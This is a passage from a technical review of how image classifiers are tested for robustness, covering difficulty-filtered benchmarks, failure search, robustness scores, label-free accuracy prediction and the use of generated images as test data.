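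The wrong option, however, was the incorrect class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest probability, rather than a random one. LLaVa processes images with the same type of CLIP network, which may be why it scored well below chance on the textures (40.5 per cent) and materials (36.3 per cent). A fairer comparison would give every model the same full list of classes, or draw the wrong option from a model unrelated to any being tested.

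### When a surrogate resembles the model under test

Selection can also change which model scores higher. In an invented example, a builder keeps only the 100 images out of 1,000 that a surrogate model misclassifies. Model A belongs to the same family as the surrogate and shares most of its mistakes, so it misclassifies most of the images kept.

| | Surrogate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
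| Errors on all 1,000 images | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Errors on the 100 selected images | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Accuracy on all images (%) | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| Accuracy on selected images (%) | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Model A is better on the full set but 30 points worse on the selected one. More images wouldn't correct the ranking, because the error is systematic rather than random.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all 18 on the questions that remained each time. On one task, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, and none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models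 changed with the choice of filter. Models almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter used the same pretrained network, and none rose. Filtering also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) found similar evidence for images in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They collected 12,332 generated images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, misclassified 78 per cent of them. Larger or differently built models that were also trained on a bigger dataset misclassified 39 to 53 per cent. The extra training data probably explains part of the gap, but the second ResNet-50's similarity to the first is a likely cause too.

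Three of the four surrogate models used to select ImageNet-D's images are CLIP models, which should put other CLIP models at a disadvantage. But those other CLIP models still scored about 22 per cent, roughly twice the score of most ImageNet-trained classifiers, and their lead was probably larger on the full pool before selection. The ranking is less certain among models that differ in how closely they resemble the surrogates. Builders can check it by repeating the selection with different surrogates.

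### Selection in current benchmarks

Test-set builders still select for difficulty, and how strictly they do so matters a lot. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about text and images that people find easy to answer. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then built groups of four closely related questions, 544 questions in all.

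That rule is much milder than ImageNet-D's. If each model is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries at a question is 64 per cent, while the chance that four models all fail on one try is about six in a million. So it isn't surprising that the five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on Humanity's First Exam in a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer all the related questions correctly on repeated tries.

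Kelly and colleagues' benchmark leaves out questions that the five models always got right, since these would be of little use for measuring consistency. The 14 per cent figure is therefore not the rate at which these models are inconsistent on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another recent test of visual perception, in its final step likewise keeps only questions that are challenging for the models under test.

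### Searching for failures

ImageNet-D's builders generated every combination on a list and then looked for failures. Other methods use each failure to decide where to look next.

Wiles and colleagues first generate many ordinary images of a class, such as a fly, and collect the ones that a classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these failures, and an image generator makes new images from the descriptions. If the classifier fails more often on "a fly on a flower" than on flies in general, the description may point to a weakness. A ResNet-50 labelled 0.0014 per cent of flies in general as bees, compared with 0.72 per cent of flies on flowers.

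Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, looked for combinations of conditions that cause errors. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible prompts. Testing all of them would take too long, so they chose 1,230 that together covered every combination of any three conditions. They generated 16 images for each prompt and ranked the prompts by how confident the classifier was in the wrong class. One of the worst was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, which classifiers mistook for a snowplough. Changing only one of the conditions didn't fool a ViT-B/16, but the full combination fooled it in 300 of 1,000 images.

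*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which searches real images instead. A person types a description, and CLIP finds matching images in LAION-5B. The person marks which ones the model being tested got wrong, and the next search looks for images similar to both the description and the failures. A language model suggests further descriptions to try. In a study, 40 people found nearly twice as many failures this way as by searching with descriptions alone. In one failure, a strong classifier labelled bananas on kitchen worktops as microwaves.

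More recent work covers other kinds of model. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses diffusion models to generate tests for ImageNet classifiers, facial attribute recognition models and driving systems. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one vision-language model to generate questions that another will answer incorrectly.

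### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

Wiles and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues both checked their discoveries on small sets of real photographs from the web.

| Failure | Classifier | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower, labelled as a bee | ResNet-50 | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net, labelled as a chain-link fence | ResNet-50 | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |
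| Orange minivan in a snowy forest, labelled as a snowplough | VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| The same minivan | ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

All four failures occur on real photographs, so the searches showed that the failures exist. But the generated images were a poor guide to how often they occur. ConvNeXt-B almost never made one of the mistakes on generated minivans, yet it made that mistake on 6 of 16 photographs. With only 16 photographs, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about 15 to 65 per cent. The photographs also aren't a representative sample, since CLIP retrieved them and the researchers then filtered them by hand.

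A search also exaggerates failure rates if the builder measures them on the same images used in the search. Suppose a classifier fails on 10 per cent of images for each of 1,230 prompts, and a builder tries 16 images per prompt. By chance alone, about four prompts will produce six or more failures, and the builder might report that the classifier fails on over a third of images from those prompts. Measuring the rates again on new images avoids this problem. Metzen and colleagues, for example, used 400 or 1,000 images to measure the error rates of the prompts they discuss.

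Gao and colleagues made the most careful check. They took 30 descriptions that people had found with AdaVision, searched LAION-5B again, removed images those people had already seen, and labelled the first 50 matching images for each description. The classifier failed on 28.5 per cent of them, compared with 1.3 per cent for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". When they collected images for the same descriptions from Google, it failed on 23 per cent. These results support the claim that the classifier often fails on the kinds of image described, at least among images that search tools find. They don't show how often such images come up in use, so failures on images of witches riding brooms, for example, may matter very little.

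The overall success rate of a search is an even weaker measure of a model, because it depends on the searcher. Jain and colleagues tested the same small model on the same 1,000 photographs with questions from different models. It answered 32 per cent of the valid questions wrongly when an untrained model wrote them, and 51 per cent when the best-trained one did. When the researchers stopped rewarding variety, the figure reached 67 per cent because the questioner kept repeating a few kinds of question that caused errors.

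An unsuccessful search also cannot show that a model has no weaknesses. Wiles and colleagues found that a model sometimes labelled Persian cats on a green background as snow leopards. When they then tried cats walking in snow, which their search had missed, the mistake was five times as common. The generator seldom put cats in snow unless prompted to.

### Recovering a rate from a selected set

A builder can have both hard images and a failure rate by keeping the whole pool, or at least a random sample of what the selection discards. Write N for the size of the pool and π_i for the probability that image i enters the test set. Let r_i be 1 if the model is right on that image and 0 if it is wrong. The estimated accuracy on the pool is

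Â = (1/N) · Σ r_i / π_i

with the sum taken over the images in the test set. An image that had a one in fifty chance of being included stands for fifty images. This works only if every image in the pool has some chance of inclusion. Under ImageNet-D's rule, an image that any surrogate classified correctly has none, so no weighting of the 4,835 published images can recover the rate.

In the earlier example with 100,000 images, the builder could keep all 2,048 shared failures and add 2,000 images drawn at random from the other 97,952. Each added image then represents about 49 of those 97,952. A new model would be right on about 410 of the shared failures and 1,952 of the added images. Its estimated accuracy is (410 + 1,952 × 49)/100,000, or 96 per cent, which matches its true accuracy on the pool. The estimate's margin of error is about 0.7 points. A purely random sample of 4,048 images would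 be about as precise, but would contain only about 83 of the shared failures, too few to study in detail. The builder needs to check labels in both parts of the set.

This gives accuracy on the pool, whose mix of images depends on the prompts and the generator. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 generated images of crayfish and found a blue one in 9 per cent of them, though only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. If a classifier failed on half the blue crayfish and 1 per cent of the others, its failure rate would be 5.4 per cent on the generated images and 1.0 per cent after reweighting to the natural proportion. The right proportion for photographs could be in between, since people are more likely to photograph a blue crayfish than a brown one.

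Even with the right proportion, generated images of crayfish may be easier to classify than photographs. Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that failed on 0.93 per cent of their ordinary generated crayfish images and 18 per cent of the crayfish images in ImageNet.

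## Scoring models and methods across shifted sets

A test with many shifts produces a large table of accuracies. CNS-Bench covers more than 40 models, 14 shifts and six slider scales, so its full table has over 3,000 entries. Anyone choosing a model needs a summary, but the usual summaries can rank the same models differently.

### Corruption errors, slopes and effective robustness

Dünkel and colleagues summarise their results with two scores from ImageNet-C, which compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E_s for an error rate at scale s, with s = 0 for the base images. For one shift, the corruption error is

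CE = Σ_s E_s(model) / Σ_s E_s(AlexNet)

and the relative corruption error is

rCE = Σ_s [E_s(model) − E_0(model)] / Σ_s [E_s(AlexNet) − E_0(AlexNet)]

The benchmark averages each score over the 14 shifts. A corruption error of 0.5 means the model makes half as many errors as AlexNet. A relative corruption error of 0.5 means the shifts add half as many errors for the model as for AlexNet.

| Model | Base images (%) | Strongest shift (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
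|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 86 | 0.298 | 0.349 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 79 | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| VMamba-B | 91 | 80 | 0.371 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 79 | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| CLIP, large | 87 | 82 | 0.445 | 0.228 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 72 | 0.485 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 73 | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 69 | 0.569 | 0.926 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 81 | 67 | 0.715 | 0.587 |

CLIP's ResNet-50 ranks last of these nine models by corruption error but fourth by relative corruption error. It is the least accurate model in the table both with and without the shifts, and its accuracy drops fairly little because it starts so low.

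Dividing by AlexNet's losses changes how much each shift counts in the average, though it can't change the order of models on a single shift, because every model has the same denominator. A shift that barely lowered AlexNet's accuracy has a small denominator, so even a small loss on it produces a large ratio. This may explain why two other CLIP models have almost identical relative corruption errors (0.591 for ViT-B/32 and 0.587 for ResNet-50), even though ViT-B/32 loses 10 points at the strongest scale and ResNet-50 loses 14.

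Another way to summarise a shift is to plot many models at once. Write x for a model's accuracy on the base images and y for its accuracy on the shifted ones, and fit the line y = a + bx across the models. The drop predicted by the line is then

x − y = (1 − b)x − a

More accurate models lose more points under a shift when the slope b is below 1, and fewer when it is above 1. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on the base images. Under one shift they score 60, 70 and 80, and under another they score 65, 70 and 75. The average loss is ten points under each shift, but the slope is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, where the best model loses 15 points and the worst loses 5.

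Vendrow and colleagues measured the slope for each of the 23 shifts in their ImageNet\* benchmark, using a wide range of ImageNet models. Putting objects in water and photographing them in studio lighting lowered average accuracy by similar amounts, but the slope was higher for water. Lighting shifts generally had lower slopes than background shifts, with changes to an object's attributes, such as its colour, in between. Pencil sketches and embroidery were so far from the other shifts that the researchers plotted them separately.

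They take this to mean that raising a model's ordinary accuracy also helps it with objects in water but helps much less with studio lighting. This fairly describes the models they tested, but a particular improvement to one model may not move it along the line. Label errors also flatten the slope a little. If a tenth of the shifted images don't show the labeled object and no model matches the wrong labels, a true slope of 1 becomes 0.9.

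Effective robustness is a model's height above the line:

effective robustness = y − (a + bx)

Effective robustness is positive when a model does better under the shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Dünkel and colleagues fitted lines to 16 ImageNet-trained models to predict accuracy under shift from accuracy on real ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt scored higher than DeiT3 on this measure, although ConvNeXt has the worse relative corruption error.

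The ranking reverses because the two measures use different bases. The models score almost the same on ImageNet photographs (83.8 and 83.7 per cent), so the line predicts almost the same shifted accuracy for both, and ConvNeXt ranks higher because it makes fewer errors on the generated images overall. DeiT3 has the smaller drop largely because it starts two points lower on the generated base images. Both rankings are correct, but a claim that one of these models is "more robust" is hard to interpret unless it states the measure and the base.

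The easy base images also make weaker models' drops larger, because these models start almost level with stronger ones. For the graffiti shift, models whose ImageNet accuracy differed by about 12 points were only about 4 points apart on unshifted generated images, but nearly 20 points apart at the strongest scale. This may partly explain why larger models had smaller drops in CNS-Bench. Within the DeiT3 family, the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, holding ordinary accuracy constant, was −0.36. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that the larger models did better because they were more accurate to begin with, not because they had more parameters.

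Effective robustness is a model's distance from the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy. The correlation between the two accuracies varied widely among the 14 shifts and the scales, and where it is weak, that distance is mostly scatter.

### Model rankings in CNS-Bench

Dünkel and colleagues draw three main conclusions from the relative corruption errors. The models are from before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but it is still useful to see how the conclusions hold up.

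The first comparison is between model designs, using models of similar size trained only on ImageNet. VMamba, which scans an image as a sequence while updating an internal state, had the lowest score (0.574). DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, scored 0.610, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.686. The older ResNet-152 and ViT scored 0.790 and 0.926.

Size helped, though not steadily. From the smallest DeiT3 to the largest, the scores were 0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574 and 0.583.

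The evidence is mixed for the remaining conclusion, that self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels, improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. All the models compared are ViT-Bs, and lower scores are better. The model trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.926, and pretraining on a much larger labelled collection improved this to 0.722. Two self-supervised methods, DINOv1 and MoCo v3, did better than that, scoring 0.636 and 0.669, but a third, MAE, did slightly worse at 0.732.

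DeiT3-B is also a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, and its 0.610 beats all three. The training recipe may therefore matter as much as the absence of labels. DINOv1's lead is uncertain too, because the supplement lists it at 0.676, which would put it just behind MoCo v3. At least one of DINOv1's entries is probably wrong, since its listed drop shrinks from 7 points to 4 between the two strongest scales, while every other model's drop grows.

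The same study also tested a classifier made from a diffusion model. It lost 10.6 points on a subset with snow and cartoon shifts, even though the images came from another diffusion model. An ordinary ViT lost 7 points and MAE lost 5.

Averaging over scales hides changes in ranking. Under the painting shift, ViT lost less accuracy than the other four designs at a low scale and more at high scales. Under the cartoon shift, the ranking stayed the same at every scale.

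Some changes of rank are bound to be noise. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied if their intervals of one standard error overlap. If the images are divided equally among the shifts, each shift has about 2,300 at each scale, and the standard error at 80 per cent accuracy is about 0.8 points. If two equally good models were tested on separate samples, their intervals would fail to overlap about one time in six. Testing them on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but five designs, 14 shifts and five scales give 700 pairwise comparisons. Dünkel and colleagues report that some of the reversals are statistically stable. They also found similar reversals with the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C, so these are not unique to generated images.

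### Failure points

Because each starting noise in CNS-Bench gives a series of related images, one can also ask when a classifier first fails on a series. The failure point is

s\*(x) = min{ s : f(x_s) ≠ y }

where x_s is the picture at scale s and y its correct label. Averaged over all the shifts, a ResNet-50 scored 91, 90, 89, 85, 80 and 72 per cent at the six scales. If it never recovered after a failure, 1 per cent of the series would have their failure point at scale 0.5, 1 per cent at 1, 4 per cent at 1.5, 5 per cent at 2 and 8 per cent at 2.5.

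The distribution of failure points shows whether a model degrades gradually or suddenly. Failures under snow built up slowly, while many failures under the cartoon shift occurred around scale 1.5. Under the painting shift, DeiT3 and ConvNeXt had similar average drops, which don't show that DeiT3's failures increased gradually while ConvNeXt's rose sharply at 1.5.

Failure points are noisier than accuracies because the benchmark measures them only in steps of 0.5, and raising the slider doesn't always strengthen the shift. A classifier that mislabels an image at scale 1 but is correct at higher scales still has its failure point at 1, so the share of series that have failed by a given scale is at least as large as the error rate at that scale. Reporting both failure points and accuracies is sensible.

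### Predicting accuracy without labels

CIFAR-10-Warehouse was built for two kinds of experiment. One is accuracy prediction, estimating a model's accuracy on a test set without using the set's labels. With a reliable method, the owner of a classifier could tell that it had begun to fail on new photographs before anyone labelled them.

Thresholded confidence relies on the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label:

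1. Run the classifier on labelled, ordinary images and record its confidence c(x) in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these images with c(x) > t equals the classifier's accuracy on them.
3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled images. The share with c(x) > t is the estimate.

If the classifier gets 920 of 1,000 ordinary images right, the threshold t is set so that 920 of the confidences exceed it. If only 700 of 1,000 new images have confidences above t, the estimated accuracy is 70 per cent. The method fails when a classifier is confidently wrong, such as when it labels a cartoon horse as a deer with 99 per cent confidence.

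The other method uses agreement between models. If two classifiers are each right on a share a of the images, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they agree on a share

a² + (1 − a)²/9

of the images. That is 81 per cent when a is 0.9 and 50 per cent when a is 0.7, so falling agreement is a sign of falling accuracy. A method called agreement-on-the-line turns this into an estimate:

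1. Run a pool of models on an ordinary labelled set and on the new unlabelled set.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on each set.
3. Plot agreement on the new set against agreement on the ordinary set, and fit a line.
4. Put the target model's known accuracy on the ordinary set into the equation of that line.

The last step relies on an observed pattern. When the accuracies of many models lie on a line, their agreements tend to lie on nearly the same line. If the fitted line is y = 1.5x − 0.65, a model with 93 per cent accuracy on the ordinary set should have about 74.5 per cent on the new set. The estimate will be too high if the models make the same mistakes, because they will agree on wrong answers.

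Sun and colleagues adapted this method to many test sets, using a pool of 70 models, or 2,415 pairs. For every method, they scored each of the 180 sets, fitted a linear regression to the scores and known accuracies of 179, and used it to predict the accuracy of the remaining set from its score. They repeated this for every set and averaged the absolute errors. For comparison, they used 188 artificially corrupted sets from the CIFAR-10 family.

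The table gives mean errors, in percentage points, for ResNet44, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The nuclear norm is a score that rises when predictions are confident and spread over all classes. Bag of prototypes compares how the features of two image sets are distributed over typical clusters.

| Method | Corrupted images | Keyword sets | Generated sets | Cartoon searches | All 180 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
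| Thresholded confidence | 3.10 | 5.45 | 6.69 | 10.07 | 6.94 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 7.30 | 5.65 |
| Bag of prototypes | 3.41 | 4.75 | 4.52 | 5.37 | 4.87 |
| Agreement between models | 3.80 | 2.37 | 8.92 | 5.51 | 4.56 |
| Average of all ten scores tested | 3.62 | 5.26 | 6.98 | 9.14 | 6.65 |

Artificial corruptions would have been a poor guide to the best method. A simple confidence score with a threshold of 0.9 did best on them, with an error of 3.06 points, but on the 180 new sets it did worse than agreement by more than two points. Of the 45 pairs among the ten scores, only 24 were in the same order on both collections, hardly more than expected by chance. The orders matched much better for two other networks, with 39 and 37 pairs in the same order.

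Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy is harder to predict on sets that differ more from the training images. That is plausible, but the design of the regression probably adds to the difference in prediction error. The corrupted sets are all of one kind, whereas in CIFAR-10-Warehouse a single line has to fit photographs, cartoons and generated images, and more than half the sets are photographs. If a score relates to accuracy differently on generated images, the line will predict their accuracy poorly, even if other generated sets would predict it well. Predictions from agreement were off by 0.84 points on the Pexels sets and 11.66 on the generated cartoons, which is consistent with the photographs dominating the fit. Fitting a separate line for each kind of image would test this.

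Which method is best overall also depends on the mix of image types. Agreement is best across the 180 sets, but if photographs, generated images and cartoons counted equally, its error would be 5.6 points, compared with 4.9 for bag of prototypes.

All the methods became less accurate as the test sets shrank towards 100 images. Removing deer and horses, which classifiers confuse, helped the methods based on confidence scores. These methods tended to overtake those based on features when the researchers used images 224 pixels wide instead of 32, with classifiers trained on a different dataset.

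### Training on one source or several

In the other experiment, on domain generalization, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on up to four sets: photographs and cartoons from Stable Diffusion, and photographs and cartoons found through Yandex. They tested each network on all 180 sets and compared ordinary training with up to ten specialised methods.

With ordinary training, the network scored 72.27 per cent using only generated photographs and 87.85 per cent using all four sets. The best method using all four sets was spectral decoupling, at 89.01 per cent. It penalises large outputs to keep the network from relying on a few strong features.

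| Training images | Number collected | Ordinary training (%) | Spectral decoupling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated photographs | 4,000 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Generated cartoons | 4,000 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Yandex photographs | 4,857 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| Yandex cartoons | 4,044 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Both generated sets and Yandex photographs | 12,857 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| All four | 16,901 | 87.9 | 89.0 |

The rise from 72 to 88 per cent may be due to the number of images rather than the number of sources, because four sources also supply four times as many images. When Sun and colleagues compared several sources with a single source of similar total size, several sources were not clearly better, though they describe this experiment as rough.

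With ordinary training, adding Yandex cartoons as the fourth source raised accuracy on Google's cartoons from 71 to 84 per cent, but on Google's photographs by only one point. Training on Yandex cartoons alone with spectral decoupling did slightly better than ordinary training on three sources. Much of the gain therefore comes from training on images like those in the test.

The benefit of spectral decoupling also depends on the training images. It added 0.4 points with generated photographs, 5.3 with Yandex cartoons, and 1.16 with all four sources. With all four sources, five of the ten specialised methods beat ordinary training and five did worse.

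Each result is an average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of about half a point for both ordinary training and spectral decoupling. The 95 per cent margin on their difference is therefore about 1.15 points, so the interval around the gain of 1.16 points barely excludes zero. That gain was also the largest of ten, and picking the largest tends to overstate the true gain. With generated photographs alone, the standard deviations were about 3 and 4 points, so three runs are too few to tell the methods apart.

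An average over sets can hide a trade-off. With three sources, SagNet, which discourages a network from relying on style, scored 83.41 per cent overall, almost the same as ordinary training at 83.46 per cent. But it scored about half a point higher on cartoons and about half a point lower on photographs.

### Whether generated photographs are really easy

The network trained on generated photographs scored 95.39 per cent on the test sets of generated photographs, higher than on any other test sets. Either these pictures are easy or the network had learned Stable Diffusion's style.

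A network trained only on Yandex photographs provides a better test because its training included no generated images. In Sun and colleagues' published results, it appears to have scored 97.72 per cent on generated photographs, compared with 93.95 per cent on Pexels, the easiest of the search sites. If so, the generated photographs are easy even for a classifier that wasn't trained on any.

The table lists 97.72 per cent under generated cartoons and 83.16 per cent under generated photographs, but these headings are probably swapped for this network. It recognised only 40 to 53 per cent of the cartoons found by search, so it is unlikely to have recognised 98 per cent of the generated ones. In a separate table, whose headings look right, accuracy on generated photographs rose to 98.71 per cent when the researchers added Yandex photographs to the two generated training sets, which supports this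 reading. If the headings were correct after all, familiarity with the generator would explain much of the 95 per cent.

Pretraining could also affect the comparison between photographs and cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* finds that ImageNet pretraining leaks information about test domains that resemble ImageNet, but not about those that are very different. Sun and colleagues don't state whether their ResNet-18 started from pretrained weights, but the small training sets and very low learning rate suggest that it did. If so, Flickr photographs would be less "unseen" than cartoons, which would widen the gap between them.

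### Why 180 sets are not 180 independent domains

The sets in CIFAR-10-Warehouse come from combining a few sources, about a dozen colours and two main wordings. The red Google set shares a ranking formula with the blue Google set, a colour filter with the red Bing set, and its ten class names with all the others. If Google tends to return tidy pictures, all 24 Google sets will be tidy.

This matters for accuracy prediction because the experiment leaves out only one set at a time. When the red Google set is left out, the regression's training data still include eleven other Google keyword sets, twelve Google cartoon sets and red sets from other sites. Someone with a new camera would have no such related sets. Leaving out all the sets from one source at a time would be a fairer test and would probably produce larger errors.

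Methods can rank differently from one test set to another. Sun and colleagues ranked methods on subgroups of images and correlated the rankings between pairs of subgroups. The correlation was 0.31 between generated photographs and images from unusual prompts, 0.44 between Google and Flickr, and 0.65 between Bing's and Baidu's cartoons. They suggest that averaging over many varied sets makes the rankings more stable. It does, but the resulting ranking is specific to that mixture of sources.

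### Resampling by source

One can account for shared sources by counting each source, rather than each set, as one piece of evidence. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on all four sets, averaged over each site's keyword sets.

| Site | Number of sets | Ordinary training (%) | Spectral decoupling (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 89.34 | 90.81 | 1.47 |
| Bing | 12 | 94.49 | 95.59 | 1.10 |
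| Baidu | 12 | 83.23 | 84.66 | 1.43 |
| 360 | 12 | 88.04 | 89.19 | 1.15 |
| Sogou | 12 | 92.96 | 93.99 | 1.03 |
| Flickr | 15 | 93.45 | 94.34 | 0.89 |
| Pexels | 20 | 96.32 | 96.96 | 0.64 |

Spectral decoupling averages 92.7 per cent over these 95 sets. If sets from the same site score about alike, treating all 95 as independent gives a 95 per cent margin of only 0.8 points. With G sites whose averages have standard deviation d, the margin should instead be

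t · d / √G

where t is 2.45 for seven sites. The average over sites is then 92.2 per cent, with a margin of 4.0 points. That is five times as wide, and it is the more honest answer to how well the network would do on photographs from an eighth site.

The comparison between methods is much more precise because a site with hard pictures lowers both methods' scores, so most of the variation between sites cancels. Spectral decoupling improves the score on every site, by an average of 1.1 points with a margin of 0.3. The site averages don't show the larger uncertainty, which comes from differences between training runs, so a report should give margins for both sites and training runs.

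Sites are not the only thing the sets share. Someone with the accuracy of every individual set can account for colours as well:

1. List each set's source, colour, wording and kind of image, and analyse photographs, cartoons and generated images separately.
2. Draw sources at random with replacement until there are as many as before, and do the same for colours.
3. Weight each set by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its colour was drawn.
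4. Pick one training run at random for each method, and compute the weighted average accuracy and the difference between methods.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

With only seven sources, this range tends to be too narrow, so it helps to publish each source's result as well. The sites probably also overlap, which makes them less independent than they look.

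There are only four sites for cartoons, and the average accuracy of 77.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 37 generated sets all come from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Resampling them can show how much accuracy varies with the prompt, but measuring variation between generators requires images from other generators.

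## Checking generated results against real photographs

Testing with several generators shows how much a score varies among generated images, but all the generators could differ from reality in the same way. To check for this, researchers have to run the same models on both generated images and photographs and compare the results.

### Why low error on generated images guarantees so little

A classifier's error on generated images limits its error on photographs only where the two distributions overlap. If the generator never produces some kinds of photograph, the earlier bound needs another term. Write u for the share of photographs that are of those kinds. Among the rest, let C be as before, so that no group of pictures is more than C times as common in reality as in the generator's output. Then

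real error ≤ u + C · (generated error)

In the earlier example, with C equal to 3 and a generated error of 2 per cent, the limit on the real error rises from 6 to 36 per cent if the generator misses 30 per cent of photographs. If it misses nearly all of them, the limit is useless. Testing on more generated images makes the estimate of the generated error more precise but doesn't change u, the share of photographs the generator misses.

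Odunlami and colleagues prove that a flexible enough classifier can be almost as accurate as possible on generated images while being almost as wrong as possible on the kinds of photographs the generator doesn't produce. No score computed from generated images alone can distinguish such a classifier from a good one.

Even if generated images are extremely close to real ones, a classifier's error on them may not match its error on photographs. Suppose every photograph had a generated copy that differed only in a faint pattern of pixels. A classifier could still detect the pattern and change its answer. Closeness gives a guarantee only if neither the classifier's answer nor the correct label can change over a short distance. For example, if the classifier's score for "bear" is 2 above the decision threshold on a generated image, and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, then every picture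 within half a unit also gets the label "bear". Odunlami and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the extra error on photographs is at most the share of photographs that lie beyond the guaranteed distance from every correctly classified generated image. However, large image classifiers seldom come with a useful limit on how fast their scores can change.

### Telling generated images from photographs

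A second network can be used to test how much the distributions of real and generated images overlap. If it separates equal numbers of the two with accuracy a, the overlap is at most 2(1 − a), so 99 per cent accuracy would mean an overlap of at most 2 per cent.

Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a vision-language model describe each one, and used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated a counterpart to every photograph, and HunyuanImage 3.0 generated 1,000, for a total of 32,200 images. A classifier based on V-JEPA, a network not trained on ImageNet, separated real from generated images almost perfectly, even within a single class of animal.

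Some of that success may come from differences in file format, as it can with other detectors. *Déjà VAE* (2026) points out that in GenImage, a collection for training detectors, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files. In one test, *Déjà VAE* controls for image size by pairing each generated image with a crop of the same size from the corresponding photograph. Odunlami and colleagues don't describe a check of this kind.

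If several networks did no better than chance at telling real images from generated ones, that would suggest that the two distributions were the same but wouldn't prove it, as *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) acknowledges. A better network might still find a difference.

Odunlami and colleagues trained their classifier on generated images with the right labels and photographs with the wrong ones. Its error was at most 0.5 per cent on generated images and 99.25 per cent on photographs. If the two kinds of image had overlapped much, similar pictures would have had contradictory labels, and no classifier could have fitted both.

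### Ordinary models trained on generated images

Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks from 14 families in the normal way, using only generated images. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The r², or share of the variation in error on photographs explained by a straight-line fit, was as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image. Since the generated images and photographs hardly overlap, they attribute this relationship to how neural networks tend to generalise.

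A high r² is easier to get when the models differ greatly in ability, and these ranged from simple networks to modern designs. People choosing a classifier usually compare similar models. If those models' error rates on generated images had a quarter of the standard deviation, with the same scatter around the line, an r² of 0.92 would fall to about 0.42.

The correlation also doesn't show how large the error on real photographs is. In an extreme case, a ResNet-50 that *When Pretty Isn't Useful* trained on Qwen images scored 97.9 per cent on new Qwen images but 9.9 per cent on photographs. Across the study's 13 generators, the rank correlation between the two accuracies works out at about −0.77. The classifiers that did best on their own generator's images tended to do worst on photographs, so a score on one generator's images can't be compared with a score on another's. This is consistent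 with the positive correlation that Odunlami and colleagues found, because they compared different models on one generator's images.

Applying the results for these 90 networks to classifiers trained on photographs is an inference. Someone building a test set usually wants to test a classifier trained on photographs, for which the generated images, rather than the photographs, are unfamiliar.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* also tests a photo-trained ResNet-50 on generated images, and the classifier was increasingly accurate on images from newer generators. With short prompts, many of the newer generators concentrate their images in a small part of the range that photographs cover, though longer captions partly correct this. A high score on short-prompt images from a new generator is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

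### Classifiers trained on photographs

*GenSyn10* gives scores for 17 classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 images, before and after further training on generated images. The table shows six of these classifiers.

| Model | Real images (%) | Generated images (%) | Generated, after further training (%) | Real, after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 94.5 |
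| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 98.3 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 73.6 |
| ViT-Base | 95.0 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 95.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.1 | 86.4 | 98.6 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 84.7 | 98.7 | 52.0 |
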